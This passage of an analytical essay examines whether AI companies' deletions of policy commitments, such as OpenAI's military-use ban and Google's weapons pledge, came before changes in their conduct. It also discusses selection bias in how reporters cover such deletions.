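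The critics' inference was right. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defending against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the agreement on classified networks followed in February 2026. But in January 2024 no one could have inferred from the deletion alone how far OpenAI would go into military work, because the old ban would have cast doubt on both the DARPA project and the Anduril partnership, which are very different kinds of military work.

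Google made a narrower pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". Google said at the time that it would continue other work with the military.

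On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list, including a ban on surveillance that violates international norms. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In a blog post, executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on AI that supports national security. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, said the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

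Google's military business grew. In July 2025 it received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, like those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in December its Gemini models became available across the department on a new platform. But Google had already shared a large Pentagon cloud contract since 2022. The pledge probably wouldn't have ruled out the new deals, since injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general chatbot. No public evidence shows that Google has since built the kind of weapon it had promised not to build, although outsiders would have difficulty seeing classified work.

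The pledge would have become a bigger obstacle in January 2026, when the Pentagon began to demand contracts that allow "any lawful use". Many uses of weapons are lawful, so Google could hardly have accepted that term without an exception while keeping the pledge. Google had removed the pledge eleven months earlier, so it can't have been responding to that demand, but the removal did make the demand easier to accept.

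### Which came first, the deletion or the conduct?

| Deletion | Related conduct before it | Related conduct after it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "military and warfare" | Cybersecurity work with DARPA | Anduril partnership, Pentagon contracts |
| Google, weapons pledge | Pentagon cloud contract | More Pentagon work, but no publicly known weapons |
| OpenAI, "safely" | None that clearly matches | None that clearly matches |
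| OpenAI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (same filing) | Restructuring into a for-profit corporation | Continued operation as one |
| Anthropic, promise to pause | No pause under the policy, as far as is known | A voluntary pause in general release |

Only OpenAI's removal of "military and warfare" clearly came before an expansion into work that the old text appeared to forbid, though a little of that work had already begun. Google's deletion came partway through a longer expansion. The words about financial return were removed after the restructuring had made them out of date. No clear change in conduct matches the removal of "safely", either before or after it. In Anthropic's case, the most visible later conduct was contrary to what many readers had expected.

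The order makes sense given what each text did. Signing a contract that a published ban forbids would obviously break a promise, so a company that wants the contract has a strong reason to remove the ban first. A company with no such plans has much less reason to touch the ban, so its deletion is fairly good evidence that the company wants such a contract. A mission statement in a tax return doesn't block any particular project, so the company can update it whenever someone gets round to it. Anthropic's promise to pause applied only under certain conditions, and the company could remove it to avoid being forced to pause while still being willing to pause by choice.

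### Deletions that nobody reports

Four cases can't show how often a deletion leads to a change in conduct, and these four are a biased sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI companies delete 100 commitments and change the matching conduct after 20 of those deletions. If reporters cover 60% of those 20 but only 10% of the other 80, they will report 12 deletions that led to a change and 8 that didn't. Someone relying on this coverage would conclude that 60% of deletions lead to a change, when the true figure is 20%.

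Reporters choose deletions about war and safety because those seem likely to matter, though they can't know the outcome in advance. The Intercept published its story eleven months before the Anduril partnership. Reporters also bring up an old deletion again whenever the company signs a contract that seems to confirm that it mattered, while deletions that led nowhere don't get this repeat coverage. Reported deletions also exclude cases in which a company changed its conduct but left the wording alone.

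Anthropic's change logs are a less selective sample, though the missing footnote shows that they are incomplete. Most of the removals they list are little known. In version 3.4, for instance, Anthropic stopped promising to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees. In version 3.0, it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the main risk categories. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think those risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. Neither change is known to affect what Anthropic's models will do for users.

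*Lazy Prices* largely avoided this problem by covering thousands of companies, newsworthy or not. A similar study of AI policies would have to collect every removal from successive versions, including those missing from the change logs, and record a prediction from each one before checking what the company did. It should also include additions, since OpenAI's addition of "safely" for 2022 attracted almost no attention until the company removed it.
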